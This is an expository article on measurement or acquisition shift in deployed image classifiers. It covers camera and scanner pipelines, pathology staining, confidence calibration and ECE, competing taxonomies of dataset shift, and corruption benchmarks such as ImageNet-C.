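# Measurement shift in deployed vision systems

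## How an image is recorded and how a classifier reads it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as tumor and normal tissue. Engineers train it on images that people have labeled, then deploy it on new ones. A measurement shift, called acquisition shift in medical imaging, is a change between training and deployment in how scenes are turned into images, such as a new scanner or a different stain. The classifier's answers may change even though the things pictured and their correct classes do not.

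*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data from unfamiliar places, includes a task in which a classifier looks for breast cancer in small patches of scanned lymph node slices from Dutch hospitals. Models trained on data from three of the hospitals (numbered 0, 3 and 4) classified 93.2% of further patches from those hospitals correctly. Their accuracy fell to 70.3% at a hospital not used in training, where guessing would give about 50%. The hospitals stain their tissue differently, as *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) notes. They also differ in their scanners. According to *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024), the three training hospitals use the same scanner, and the dataset's other two hospitals each use a different one. *The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional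 Training* (2025) identifies these as a 3DHistech model at the three training hospitals and a Hamamatsu and a Philips at the others.

The 23-point gap does not isolate the effect of stain and scanner, because the two accuracies come from different patients and the new hospital's slides may be harder to classify. Tumors are not rarer there, since about half the patches in every part of the dataset contain one. Still, this is a typical case of measurement shift, in which a model learns from one set of images, its source data, and is then applied to another, its target data, recorded with different equipment.

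### From the scene to the file

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides how a digital photograph is made into four steps: light arrives, a sensor converts it into an electrical signal, the camera processes the signal, and the result becomes an image. Something can change at each step after deployment.

An image begins with light, whose position, strength and color affect shadows, detail and hue, so new lamps in a factory hall alter every picture the inspection camera takes. The lens then focuses the light through an opening called the aperture. A wide aperture admits more light but keeps a thinner slice of the scene in focus, and objects outside that slice blur. Lenses and their mountings also vary and age. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) lists noise factors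 for car cameras, including misalignment between sensor and lens from assembly, electronic aging, and parts loosened by vibration. Two cameras of the same model can therefore differ when new, and differ more as they age.

The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, each of which turns incoming photons into charge. The exposure time determines how long the photodiodes collect photons. Photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel that collects *N* of them on average fluctuates by about √*N*, which is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. The gain, which photographers set as ISO, then multiplies the signal. This brightens a dark picture but amplifies the fluctuation by the same factor.

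This is why a new exposure rule matters even when the pictures look equally bright. If a firmware update makes the camera use shorter exposures at higher gain, moving objects blur less and every image has more grain. Manufacturers design automatic exposure for human taste, so it does not safeguard the classifier. Baek and colleagues point out that the best settings for a viewer may not be the best for a model.

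Sensors also drift without any update. Heat adds noise, and *Stagioni* (2020) cites evidence that classification accuracy drops as the sensor warms. Individual pixels fail over the years, and *Device (In)Dependence of Deep Learning-based Image Age Approximation* (2024) describes how these defects accumulate steadily enough for investigators to estimate a photograph's age from them. Cameras carry a map of bad pixels and fill them in from their neighbors, but a map made at the factory doesn't include pixels that fail later.

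What leaves the sensor is far from a picture. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) lays out the usual processing, which a dedicated chip performs in milliseconds:

1. The chip subtracts the small value that the sensor reports in total darkness, repairs known bad pixels and brightens the edges, where the lens delivers less light.
2. Each photodiode sits behind a red, green or blue filter and so records one color. Demosaicing estimates the other two from neighboring pixels, which means that interpolation supplies two thirds of the color values in the finished image.
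3. White balance divides each color channel by an estimate of the light source's color, so that white paper looks white under a yellow lamp.
4. The chip converts the sensor's own colors to a standard color space, adjusts them to the maker's taste, and applies a tone curve that squeezes 10 to 14 bits of brightness per pixel into 8 to 10.
5. Noise reduction smooths away grain, and some fine detail with it. Its place in the order varies.

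Manufacturers tune these steps as they choose, so two of them can use the same chip and produce different pictures. Some sell the same camera with more vivid colors in Asia and South America than in Europe. The pipeline in *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) has similar steps but uses neural networks for denoising and demosaicing, so a software update could replace either one entirely without a change in hardware.

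Processing alone can change whether a classifier labels a photograph correctly. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) took raw photographs from two phones and converted each with two desktop programs, as stand-ins for two camera chips. A standard classifier got 14% of the photographs right in one version and wrong in the other. Processing can rearrange what the sensor recorded, but it cannot recover detail that the sensor missed.

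The camera then compresses the image, usually as a JPEG, and discards some fine detail to save space. Cidon and colleagues saved the same raw photographs at three JPEG qualities. The classifier's answer was right at one quality and wrong at another for 7.6% of the photographs, but its overall accuracy barely changed (54.0% to 54.5%) because the gains and losses canceled out.

Before classification, software must decode the file and resize the image to the dimensions the model expects. Developers easily overlook these steps, but a change in the resizing method can lower accuracy even when the camera stays the same. *SysNoise* (2023) tested a common network, ResNet-50, with resizing methods other than the one used in its training. The network scored 76.6% with the original method, bilinear interpolation in the Pillow library. It scored 75.3% with the nominally identical method in another library,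 OpenCV, and 72.1% with nearest-neighbor interpolation, which copies the closest pixel instead of averaging several.

A new phone model changes most of the chain at once. Cidon and colleagues also mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and photographed the same pictures with each. For between 14% and 17% of the images, the classifier was right on at least one phone's photo and wrong on another's. The setting is artificial, with five kinds of object shown on a monitor, but it keeps the scene nearly the same across phones, unlike everyday photography.

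### The medical counterpart

In pathology, recording an image begins with preparing the tissue. A laboratory preserves it (fixation), slices it thinly and stains it, most often with hematoxylin and eosin, which color cell nuclei blue and their surroundings pink. A scanner then digitizes the slide, and the scanner vendor's software processes the image. A new reagent or staining protocol changes the colors much as a new white balance would, but the change is in the tissue itself.

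Researchers can vary stain and scanner separately. The PLISM dataset, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses, contains consecutive slices of the same tissue, stained under 13 conditions and scanned on 7 scanners, for 91 versions. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) measured the scanner's effect on detectors trained to find dividing cells in breast tumors. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of cells found with the share of detections that are correct, was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from a single different scanner.

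Quality-control tools are fragile in the same way. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) presents a classifier that recognizes how a laboratory fixed its tissue. It correctly classified 89% of slides from the hospital where it was developed and 81% from a collection scanned on another scanner of the same brand, but only 56% and 50% at two hospitals with other brands. Those hospitals presumably differ in more than their scanners, so the brand may not explain the whole drop.

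Radiology images also vary with the machine that records them. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a model trained on brain scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and deployed on ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's mammography system would have recalled 10.9% of women for further tests with images from a newer machine and 6.3% with images from an older machine by the same manufacturer. The paper also lists changes in image postprocessing among the shifts to expect in any deployed system.

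### Features, scores and confidence

A trained classifier has two parts. The feature extractor is a long stack of layers that turns an image *x* into a vector *z* of several hundred or more numbers, its features. Many extractors include batch normalization, which rescales intermediate values using averages from training. The head is the final layer. It holds a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* for each class *k*, computes a score for each, and passes the scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and lets them sum to one:

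$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The class with the largest *p* is the prediction, and its *p* is the model's confidence. With a score of 2 for tumor and 0 for normal, the confidence is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The confidence depends only on the differences between scores. Because the values must sum to one, no softmax output can indicate that an image resembles nothing in the source data.

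The extractor and the head need not be trained together. In pathology, developers now often take a foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge numbers of slides, freeze it as the extractor and train only a small head. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) tests such models in this role. Despite their broad pretraining, these extractors have so far remained sensitive to the scanner. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) put a simple linear head on three frozen extractors, using patches from the same Dutch hospitals as in the opening case, and could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a test of 20 pathology foundation models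 that also found persistent sensitivity to such non-biological differences. A trace of the scanner in the features does not necessarily cause errors, though. In their main study, on liver scans, Pritha and colleagues found that the strength of the trace did not predict how well a model transferred to a new scanner.

What matters is how the trace meets the head. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* suggests that changing the scanner moves the features of all images by roughly the same offset. Call it *d*. The gap between the tumor score and the normal score then changes by

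$$(w_{\text{tumor}} - w_{\text{normal}}) \cdot d$$

for every slide alike. If *d* is at right angles to the difference between the weight vectors, nothing happens. If the gap falls by 1.5, a slide that had a gap of 2 keeps its label, but its confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.62, and a slide that had a gap of 1 flips from tumor to normal. The order of the slides, from most to least suspicious, stays the same. This simple picture fits a pattern that *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports from earlier work: when laboratories rescan the same slides on other machines, models rank them about as well as before while the probabilities move. Real offsets are only roughly constant, so some reordering is likely as well.

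### Why nobody notices at once

Anyone with correct labels for the target images could detect such a change by counting the classifier's mistakes. A deployed system usually lacks those labels, because its job is to produce them. Castro and colleagues therefore conclude that performance after deployment is difficult or impossible to assess.

Sometimes the correct answers are not known for years. In the retrospective part of their study, Kelly and colleagues allowed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. When they ran the system alongside live screening at two services, they needed a signal within weeks, so they used the recall rate instead. The system's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and they raised its threshold for recall. This was sensible, but they could not tell from the recall rate which recalls were mistaken.

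### Calibration

Without labels, the most obvious thing to check is the model's own confidence, but how useful that is depends on calibration. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches the true probability that its prediction is correct. For example, nine in ten of the predictions it makes at confidence 0.9 should be correct.

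The most popular measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin *B*, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

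In an example with 100 predictions, a model makes 60 at confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, so its accuracy is 0.60 and there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A model that is right half the time and always reports a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE does not mean a model is accurate.

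The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 28 of the 40 less confident predictions in the example were correct, that group would be underconfident by 0.10, the first would still be overconfident by 0.10, and the ECE with two bins would be 0.10. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.76, so the ECE would fall to 0.02 because the two errors partly cancel. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE because each contains few predictions. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the accuracy of ten predictions made at confidence 0.9 will differ from 0.9 by about 0.07 on average through chance, and the formula counts this difference as error. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the measure is sensitive to small test sets as well as to binning. Two ECEs are comparable only if they were calculated with the same bins and similar numbers of images.

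Computing the expected calibration error (ECE) requires labeled images. A hospital can compute it on its source data and correct the classifier's confidence there, for instance by temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one fitted constant. It can't do either for images from a new scanner until someone has labeled them.

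## What counts as a measurement shift

A remedy for one kind of change between source and target data can do harm under another. If a hospital starts to treat fewer cancer patients, a light adjustment for the new cancer rate can repair its classifier's probabilities. If the real cause is a new scanner, the same adjustment can make calibration much worse, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. Choosing a remedy therefore requires knowing what kind of change has occurred, which is difficult for measurement shift because the literature has two accounts of it that conflict on some common cases.

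### Which factor changes

A labeled dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is an image and Y its class. There are two ways to split this distribution into factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The first split multiplies how often each image occurs by the probability of each class given the image. The second multiplies the frequency of each class by the distribution of images within it. The textbook types of shift differ in which factor changes:

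- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. ("Covariates" is the statistician's word for a model's inputs.)
- Label shift, or prevalence shift in medicine: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes, so that the same image now calls for a different answer.

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) illustrates concept shift with chest X-rays. Doctors used to label a patchy haze as bacterial pneumonia, but after 2020 they might label it as COVID-19.

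Label shift is easy to misstate. Both *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) and Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, define it as above, with P(X | Y) fixed. Roschewitz and colleagues print P(Y | X) as the fixed quantity, which cannot be right in general. Suppose that crowded, dark nuclei appear in 90% of tumor patches and 10% of normal ones. If half of all patches contain tumor, a patch with such nuclei is a tumor with probability 0.9. If only a tenth of patches contain tumor and nothing else changes, the probability is

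$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

The images within each class look the same as before, but P(Y | X) has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5. The mistake seems confined to the definition, since Roschewitz and colleagues estimate new class frequencies with a method that relies on a fixed P(X | Y).

The types also overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that P(X) can change only if P(Y) or P(X | Y) also changes, because P(X) is the sum of P(X | Y) P(Y) over the classes. If no image could belong to two classes, a change in class frequencies leaves P(Y | X) at 0 or 1 everywhere and satisfies the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. To distinguish the two, the paper requires P(X | Y) to change under covariate shift.

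Which factor stays fixed depends on what causes what. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but the risk to a person with given habits stays the same. Here X is a cause of Y, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. In most diagnostic images, the disease (Y) causes the appearance (X). Storkey warns that in such cases a change in the process that generates the data will generally change P(Y | X), even if a model of P(Y | X) worked well before.

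### A measurement of something unseen

Storkey's chapter begins with a camera company that has developed recognition software for its own cameras and wants to sell it for use on other cameras. He calls the problem domain shift, a term he borrows from linguistics, and defines it as a change in the system of measurement or description. The label depends on an underlying quantity *x*₀, but the data contain only a recorded version *x* = *f*(*x*₀), and *f* may differ between training and deployment. Examples include prices recorded before and after inflation, and lengths recorded in meters and in inches.

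Storkey's photographic example is gamma correction, which replaces each brightness *v* between 0 and 1 with *v* raised to a fixed power. With an exponent of 1/2.2, a middle gray of 0.5 becomes 0.73. Two cameras with different exponents record the same wall differently, but one can estimate the difference by matching the distributions of pixel values in photographs of similar scenes, and then undo it. Storkey treats the change the same way when a single camera moves from a well-lit place to a badly lit one, so the idea included lighting from the start.

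Under domain shift, P(Y | *x*₀) stays fixed, but P(Y | *x*) changes when *f* does. (The caption to Storkey's diagram has P(y | *x*₀) for both distributions, evidently a misprint.) The change in P(Y | *x*) suggests that domain shift differs from covariate shift, and Storkey lists the two separately.

Castro and colleagues apply the idea to medicine. The image X is an imperfect measurement of the patient's true anatomy Z, which no one observes. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z), so the same body would produce a different image.

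One way to place measurement shift among other shifts is to ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. The test is to imagine that someone had digitally edited the image before it was labeled, and ask whether the label would change. The outline a radiologist draws around a tumor on a scan would change, so the image causes that label. A biopsy result would not, so in that case the disease causes the image. The same photograph of a mole can come with either kind of label, a doctor's visual judgment that the mole looks suspicious or a laboratory's diagnosis.

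The two directions give two chains of factors:

$$\text{image causes label:}\quad P(Z)\,P(X\mid Z)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

$$\text{label causes image:}\quad P(Y)\,P(Z\mid Y)\,P(X\mid Z)$$

Castro and colleagues give each factor's change its own name. Acquisition shift is the only type that can occur in both chains.

| Factor that changes | Name | Direction | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X \| Z) | Acquisition shift | Either | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol |
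| P(Z) | Population shift | Image causes label | Age, sex, diet, genetics |
| P(Y \| X) | Annotation shift | Image causes label | Labeling policy, annotators' experience |
| P(Y) | Prevalence shift | Label causes image | Balance of sick and healthy patients |
| P(Z \| Y) | Manifestation shift | Label causes image | How a disease shows in the body |

The gain over the textbook scheme is clearest for manifestation shift. When the disease causes the image, the distribution of images within a class combines two things:

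$$P(X\mid Y) = \int P(X\mid Z)\,P(Z\mid Y)\,dZ$$

A change in P(X | Y) can therefore come from the scanner or from the body. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a change in the body. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier trained on treated patients may rely on the drain. If a patient's lung has recovered but the drain is still in place, the classifier can wrongly report a collapsed lung, even if the X-ray machine has not changed.

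Without Z, it is hard to classify the shift caused by a new scanner. Abdelsamea and colleagues mention differences between scanners under both covariate shift and conditional shift, their name for a change in P(X | Y). Castro and colleagues think manifestation shift cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about how the disease differs, but they list several ordinary remedies for acquisition shift, such as resampling scans to a common resolution and normalizing their intensities. The weakness of their scheme is that Z is unobserved, so deciding whether P(X | Z) or P(Z | Y) has changed usually requires knowing how the images were produced. They recommend first collecting records of devices, protocols, patients and annotation.

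### A definition by remedy

The term "measurement shift" comes from Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*. They start from Storkey's picture. A hidden description L of the scene, such as the shape and pose of its objects, combines with an environment E, such as the lighting, the camera and the background, to produce the image:

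$$X = m_E(L)$$

When the environment changes from source *s* to target *t*, the mapping changes from *m_s* to *m_t*. So far this is domain shift in Storkey's sense. Eastwood and colleagues then single out the domain shifts for which restoring the source features is enough to restore performance, and call these measurement shifts. In symbols, if *g_s* is the original feature extractor, what they want is a new extractor *g_t* with

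$$g_t(m_t(L)) = g_s(m_s(L)) \quad \text{for every } L$$

Every scene would then yield the same features through the new camera as through the old one, and the head could stay unchanged. They chose the name because such shifts "generally arise from a change in measurement system", but under their definition a shift qualifies by how it can be remedied, whatever its cause.

It follows, though they do not spell this out, that whether something is a measurement shift depends on the classifier as well as the data. Suppose one classifier recognizes tumors by the shape of their cells, and another by a shade of pink that happened to be common in the source laboratory's tumor slides. At a hospital where that shade has nothing to do with cancer, recovering the first classifier's features would be enough, but recovering the second's would not. Under Castro and colleagues' definition, the classifier makes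 no difference.

A shift can also be reversible in principle even if unlabeled images don't reveal how to reverse it, so the two questions are best kept separate. Eastwood and colleagues describe a case in which L is a cloud of points that spreads equally in all directions, the device rotates the cloud, and the label is the first coordinate of the original. Rotating the cloud back would undo the shift. But the rotated cloud has the same distribution as the original, so unlabeled data can't reveal the angle, and their method of matching feature distributions fails.

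### Is it a kind of covariate shift?

Several papers treat measurement shift as a form of covariate shift. Dombrowski and colleagues reason that a new measurement process changes the images, so they count acquisition shift as a subcategory of covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues do the same, although one of them, Ben Glocker, also co-authored the scheme by Castro and colleagues, which pairs covariate shift with population shift and lists acquisition shift separately. More recently, *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) uses "sensor-level covariate shifts" for the effects of lighting and camera settings.

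The argument shows that a new device changes P(X), but not that P(Y | X) stays fixed, which covariate shift also requires. A toy example from Eastwood and colleagues shows how this second condition can fail. The hidden state L is −1 or +1, and the label Y equals L. The recorded value X is a random number within 0.5 of L, plus an offset E that depends on the device. E is 0 for the source device and 2 for the target device.

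| Device | Values of X when Y = −1 | Values of X when Y = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source, E = 0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Target, E = 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 |

A reading of *x* = 1 always means class +1 on the source device and class −1 on the target device. P(Y = +1 | X = 1) therefore falls from 1 to 0, the largest possible change, so this is not covariate shift. It is not label shift either, because the classes are as frequent as before and the values within each class have moved. The objects being measured have not changed. The best source classifier, which uses the sign of *x*, now assigns +1 to everything, but subtracting 2 from each reading would make it perfect again.

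The usual treatment for covariate shift would not help here. Castro and colleagues describe it as weighting each source example by the ratio of its density in the target data to its density in the source data, so that training concentrates on inputs that will occur in the target data. If the two classes are equally common, source values between 0.5 and 1.5 get a weight of 1, and those between −1.5 and −0.5 get a weight of 0 because the target device never produces them. This leaves only examples of class +1, so a classifier trained on them will assign +1 to everything, as the old one did, and be right half the time.

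Dombrowski and colleagues' own definitions support the same conclusion. They restrict covariate shift to problems in which the image determines the label. Where the label determines the image, they use "concept shift" for a change in P(X | Y) with P(Y) fixed. Using a new scanner on the same mix of biopsied tumors causes such a change. A separate name is better, however, because "concept shift" would wrongly suggest to most readers that the concept of a tumor has changed.

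Still, describing a measurement shift as covariate shift is often a fair approximation. It holds when one labeling rule gives the right answer for both source and target images. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. A person can name the animal in both using the same rule. The same is true of many camera changes, since a person can still recognize a frog in a slightly grainy photograph.

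Images tend to carry traces of the device that made them, which helps. If the offset in the toy case were 10 instead of 2, the target values would lie between 8.5 and 11.5, where the source device produces nothing, and no value would have two meanings. Real images may often be like this. Pritha and colleagues could identify a tissue patch's hospital from its features, so a tumor patch from one hospital probably seldom coincides with a normal patch from another. A single rule P(Y | X) then covers both devices, but it is of little use because the source data contain no examples of the part that applies to the new one. Castro and colleagues similarly argue that, under population shift, training makes sense only if the source images cover the variation that the target images will show.

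The approximation is poor when the label depends on the absolute level of a quantity that the device also affects. For example, a classifier might grade how strongly a stain has colored the nuclei. If a new reagent stains everything darker, a moderate case can look exactly like a severe case from the old laboratory, so *x* = 1 again has two meanings.

The assumption that the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed can be poor for the features inside a classifier even when it is good for the images themselves. A feature extractor may discard the details that distinguish two devices, so that a tumor slide from the new scanner gets the features that normal slides from the old one used to get. The relationship between the classifier head's inputs and the correct labels then changes, regardless of how a pathologist would read the two images.

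### When the information is gone

Gamma correction and a constant offset are reversible, so they are measurement shifts under both the definition by cause and the definition by remedy. The two definitions differ on changes that destroy information.

Suppose the target device in the toy case has no offset but more noise, so that X lies anywhere within 1.5 of L. Class −1 now covers values from −2.5 to 0.5, and class +1 covers values from −0.5 to 2.5. A third of each class falls between −0.5 and 0.5, where the two classes are equally likely and no classifier can do better than chance. The best possible accuracy is therefore 5/6, or 83%, compared with 100% on the source device. This is a clear case of acquisition shift, because only P(X | Z) has changed, but no new extractor can restore the original features.

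Real cameras lose information in similar ways. When a sensor saturates, a bright cloud and a slightly brighter one both get the maximum value, and no later processing can separate them. Strong blur averages neighboring pixels until fine texture disappears into the noise. A lower-resolution scanner may leave no trace of a small lesion in the image. In each case, different scenes produce the same image, or images too similar to tell apart.

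Eastwood and colleagues' results suggest that such losses were modest in their tests. They applied 13 artificial shifts to handwritten characters. Their classifier recognized 89.4% of the unaltered characters, and versions trained with correct labels on the shifted characters averaged 86.8%, which they treat as an upper bound on what adaptation without labels could achieve. The 2.6-point gap may reflect lost information, but the versions trained on shifted characters also had fewer examples to learn from.

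Those who define measurement shift by its remedy count even blur and noise as examples, and treat computed corruptions in general as a subset, so they cannot mean that performance must return fully to its old level. Read charitably, they mean that a classifier needs only the old features, to the extent that these can still be extracted from the new images. Even so, the definition by cause is easier to apply. An engineer knows when a hospital has replaced its scanner, and can then ask how much of the lost accuracy is recoverable. Under the definition by remedy, the engineer would have to answer that question before knowing whether the problem is a measurement shift.

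### When the label comes from the image

Both accounts are simplest when labels come from outside the image, as with a biopsy, but many labels are made from the image itself. Castro and colleagues discuss radiologists who outline brain tumors by hand on MRI scans. The outlines depend on the scan's resolution and contrast, so a new scanner can change the labels along with the images. A model trained on these outlines learns to reproduce how radiologists annotate scans, which is not necessarily the true extent of the tumor.

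The term "covariate shift" fits best here. Suppose an annotator in the toy case doesn't know about the offset and labels every positive reading +1. On the target device all readings are positive, so all labels are +1. The annotator's rule, P(Y | X), has not changed, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense. The old classifier agrees with every new label but is wrong about L half the time.

A hospital could make the same mistake when it tests a classifier on a new scanner. If the scanner shows small lesions too faintly for the classifier to find, the radiologist who labels the test scans may miss them too, and the measured accuracy will look fine. Labels from biopsies or years of follow-up avoid this problem.

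Annotators who know about the new device may instead compensate for it, for example by drawing a tumor's edge slightly beyond what they can see. Their labels then follow the anatomy more closely, but the rule that connects image to label has changed, so under Castro and colleagues' scheme the hospital has an annotation shift as well as an acquisition shift. Labels taken from radiology reports are even harder to classify, because a report may rest partly on blood tests or other results that the image does not show, and one cannot assume that the image alone caused the label.

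### Night, fog and brick walls

Eastwood and colleagues count changes in lighting and weather as measurement shifts, with self-driving cars as their example. There is a good case for including lighting, because a pedestrian is the same at noon and at dusk, but less light reaches the sensor at dusk. However, a street at night also has fewer pedestrians than by day, and the cars have their headlights on. The first difference changes how often each class occurs and the second changes how a class looks, but neither is a change in how the scene is recorded. A dataset of night photographs therefore usually mixes a measurement shift with other changes. Photographing the same parked car under brighter and dimmer lamps would isolate the measurement shift.

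Whether an effect such as fog belongs to the scene or to the measurement depends on what the label describes, so neither account settles the question unless the task is known. Fog is part of the weather, but it also scatters light between the object and the lens, much as a dirty lens would. It makes sense to treat fog as part of the measurement when classifying vehicles, but not when classifying weather, since fog is then what the label describes. Dense fog can also hide distant objects completely, and the information about them is then lost, as with saturation.

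Background changes are a harder case for the definitions. The 13 artificial shifts of Eastwood and colleagues include characters placed on pictures of bricks or grass. No camera makes this change; a program has to identify the character's pixels and change the rest separately, which is why they do not class these shifts with ordinary corruptions such as blur. They do class them as measurement shifts, because the background is part of E in their notation and the strokes that identify a letter are still present. A definition by cause would exclude them, because a letter painted on a brick wall is a different scene from a letter on plain paper, even if the same camera photographs both. These shifts are useful for testing methods that restore features, but they are weak evidence of what a new camera would do.

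### Hospitals that differ in several ways

A new device often comes with new patients. In Castro and colleagues' example, a model moves from a 3-tesla research scanner to 1.5-tesla ones, and the research scans come mostly from older people. The new patients differ in age, and therefore in the size and appearance of their brains and in which tumors they tend to have. This is population shift, and it would remain even if a hospital corrected perfectly for the scanner.

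The lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals are a similar mixture. Eastwood and colleagues use them as their example of a real-world measurement shift, yet attribute the differences to staining, imaging equipment and patient populations together. They advise assuming measurement shift when staining or imaging is known to differ but the populations are similar, for instance in cancer rate. This is a reasonable working rule, but patients can differ between hospitals even when the cancer rate is the same. If one hospital sees more advanced tumors, the features of its slides should differ from the source's, and a method that forces them to match would treat a real difference between patients as a scanner artifact.

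A difference in class frequencies, called label shift, is a clearer violation. Eastwood and colleagues state that it breaks the assumption behind measurement shift, because L must have the same distribution in the source and target data. If half of the source images show tumors and only a tenth of the target images do, the two sets of features should not match, and making them match would push at least 40% of the target images to the wrong side of the decision boundary. Roschewitz and colleagues use the term mixed shift when both the images and the class frequencies change, and they use statistical tests to separate the two changes.

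Selection can produce something like a measurement shift even when the equipment stays the same. If researchers discard noisy or low-contrast scans when they assemble a training set, the deployed classifier will receive worse images than it was trained on. Castro and colleagues consider this similar to acquisition shift, although the scanner still images patients the same way and only the selection of images differs.

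The hardest case arises when device and diagnosis are correlated in the source data. Pérez-García and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays in which the COVID-19 cases and the negative cases came from different hospital sources. The classifier could tell the groups apart by differences in how the hospitals recorded their images, such as the markers on the films. When the researchers used an image generator to remove the signs of disease but keep the hospital's marks, the classifier still predicted COVID-19. They call this acquisition shift, which is defensible if shifts are classified by cause, since the failure appears when patients without the disease are imaged the way the positive cases were. It is not a measurement shift if shifts are classified by remedy, because the classifier's features encode the hospital, and even restoring them perfectly at a new site would reproduce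 the error.

### Two benchmarks that do not qualify

Researchers have often tested methods for adapting models on Office-31, which contains pictures of office objects from different sources, and VisDA-C, in which a classifier is trained on computer-generated images and tested on real photographs. Eastwood and colleagues argue that neither contains measurement shift, so results on them are weak evidence of how well a method would handle a new camera or scanner.

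Office-31 involves concept shift, because the objects labeled "desk chair" in one source look so unlike those in another that the label means something different. An extractor that recovered exactly the features it used to find in the first kind of chair would recover the wrong features for the second.

VisDA-C does not count as a measurement shift because a classifier trained on its synthetic images needs new features to recognize its photographs, and vice versa. The synthetic "person" class contains only two computer-generated people, rendered from different angles and in different light. A classifier can do very well on these images by memorizing peculiarities of the two figures, but these do not help it recognize other people in photographs. In the reverse direction, a classifier trained on photographs tends to rely on texture that the synthetic images lack. The class frequencies also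 differ, with cars shown in 8% of the synthetic images and 19% of the real ones.

VisDA-C does not meet the definition by cause because its rendered and photographed images differ in what they show as well as in how they were made. Rendering and photographing are both ways of turning a scene into an image, so VisDA-C would qualify if someone had modeled the specific people and objects in the photographs and rendered those models.

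Even here, whether the shift counts as a measurement shift depends partly on the classifier. Eastwood and colleagues pretrained the network on a large collection of ordinary photographs, which gave it more general features, and evened out the class frequencies. Restoring the source features then worked almost as well as learning new ones. Without pretraining, every method they tried failed.

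## Corruption benchmarks that simulate a changed camera

VisDA-C and the hospital slides mix a change in recording with other changes. Corruption benchmarks avoid this by using a program to alter every image in a labeled test set, for example by adding noise. Researchers call such an alteration a corruption. The scenes and labels stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption. How well this loss predicts the effect of a new camera depends on how closely the corruption resembles what cameras do to images.

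### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of this kind. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which cover 1,000 classes. This produces 75 altered copies of the whole set. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. Where possible, a corruption varies from image to image, so the fog, for example, differs between photographs.

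Each family also has one extra corruption that researchers can use to tune a method without using the main 15. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how a model performs under changes that were not in its training data.

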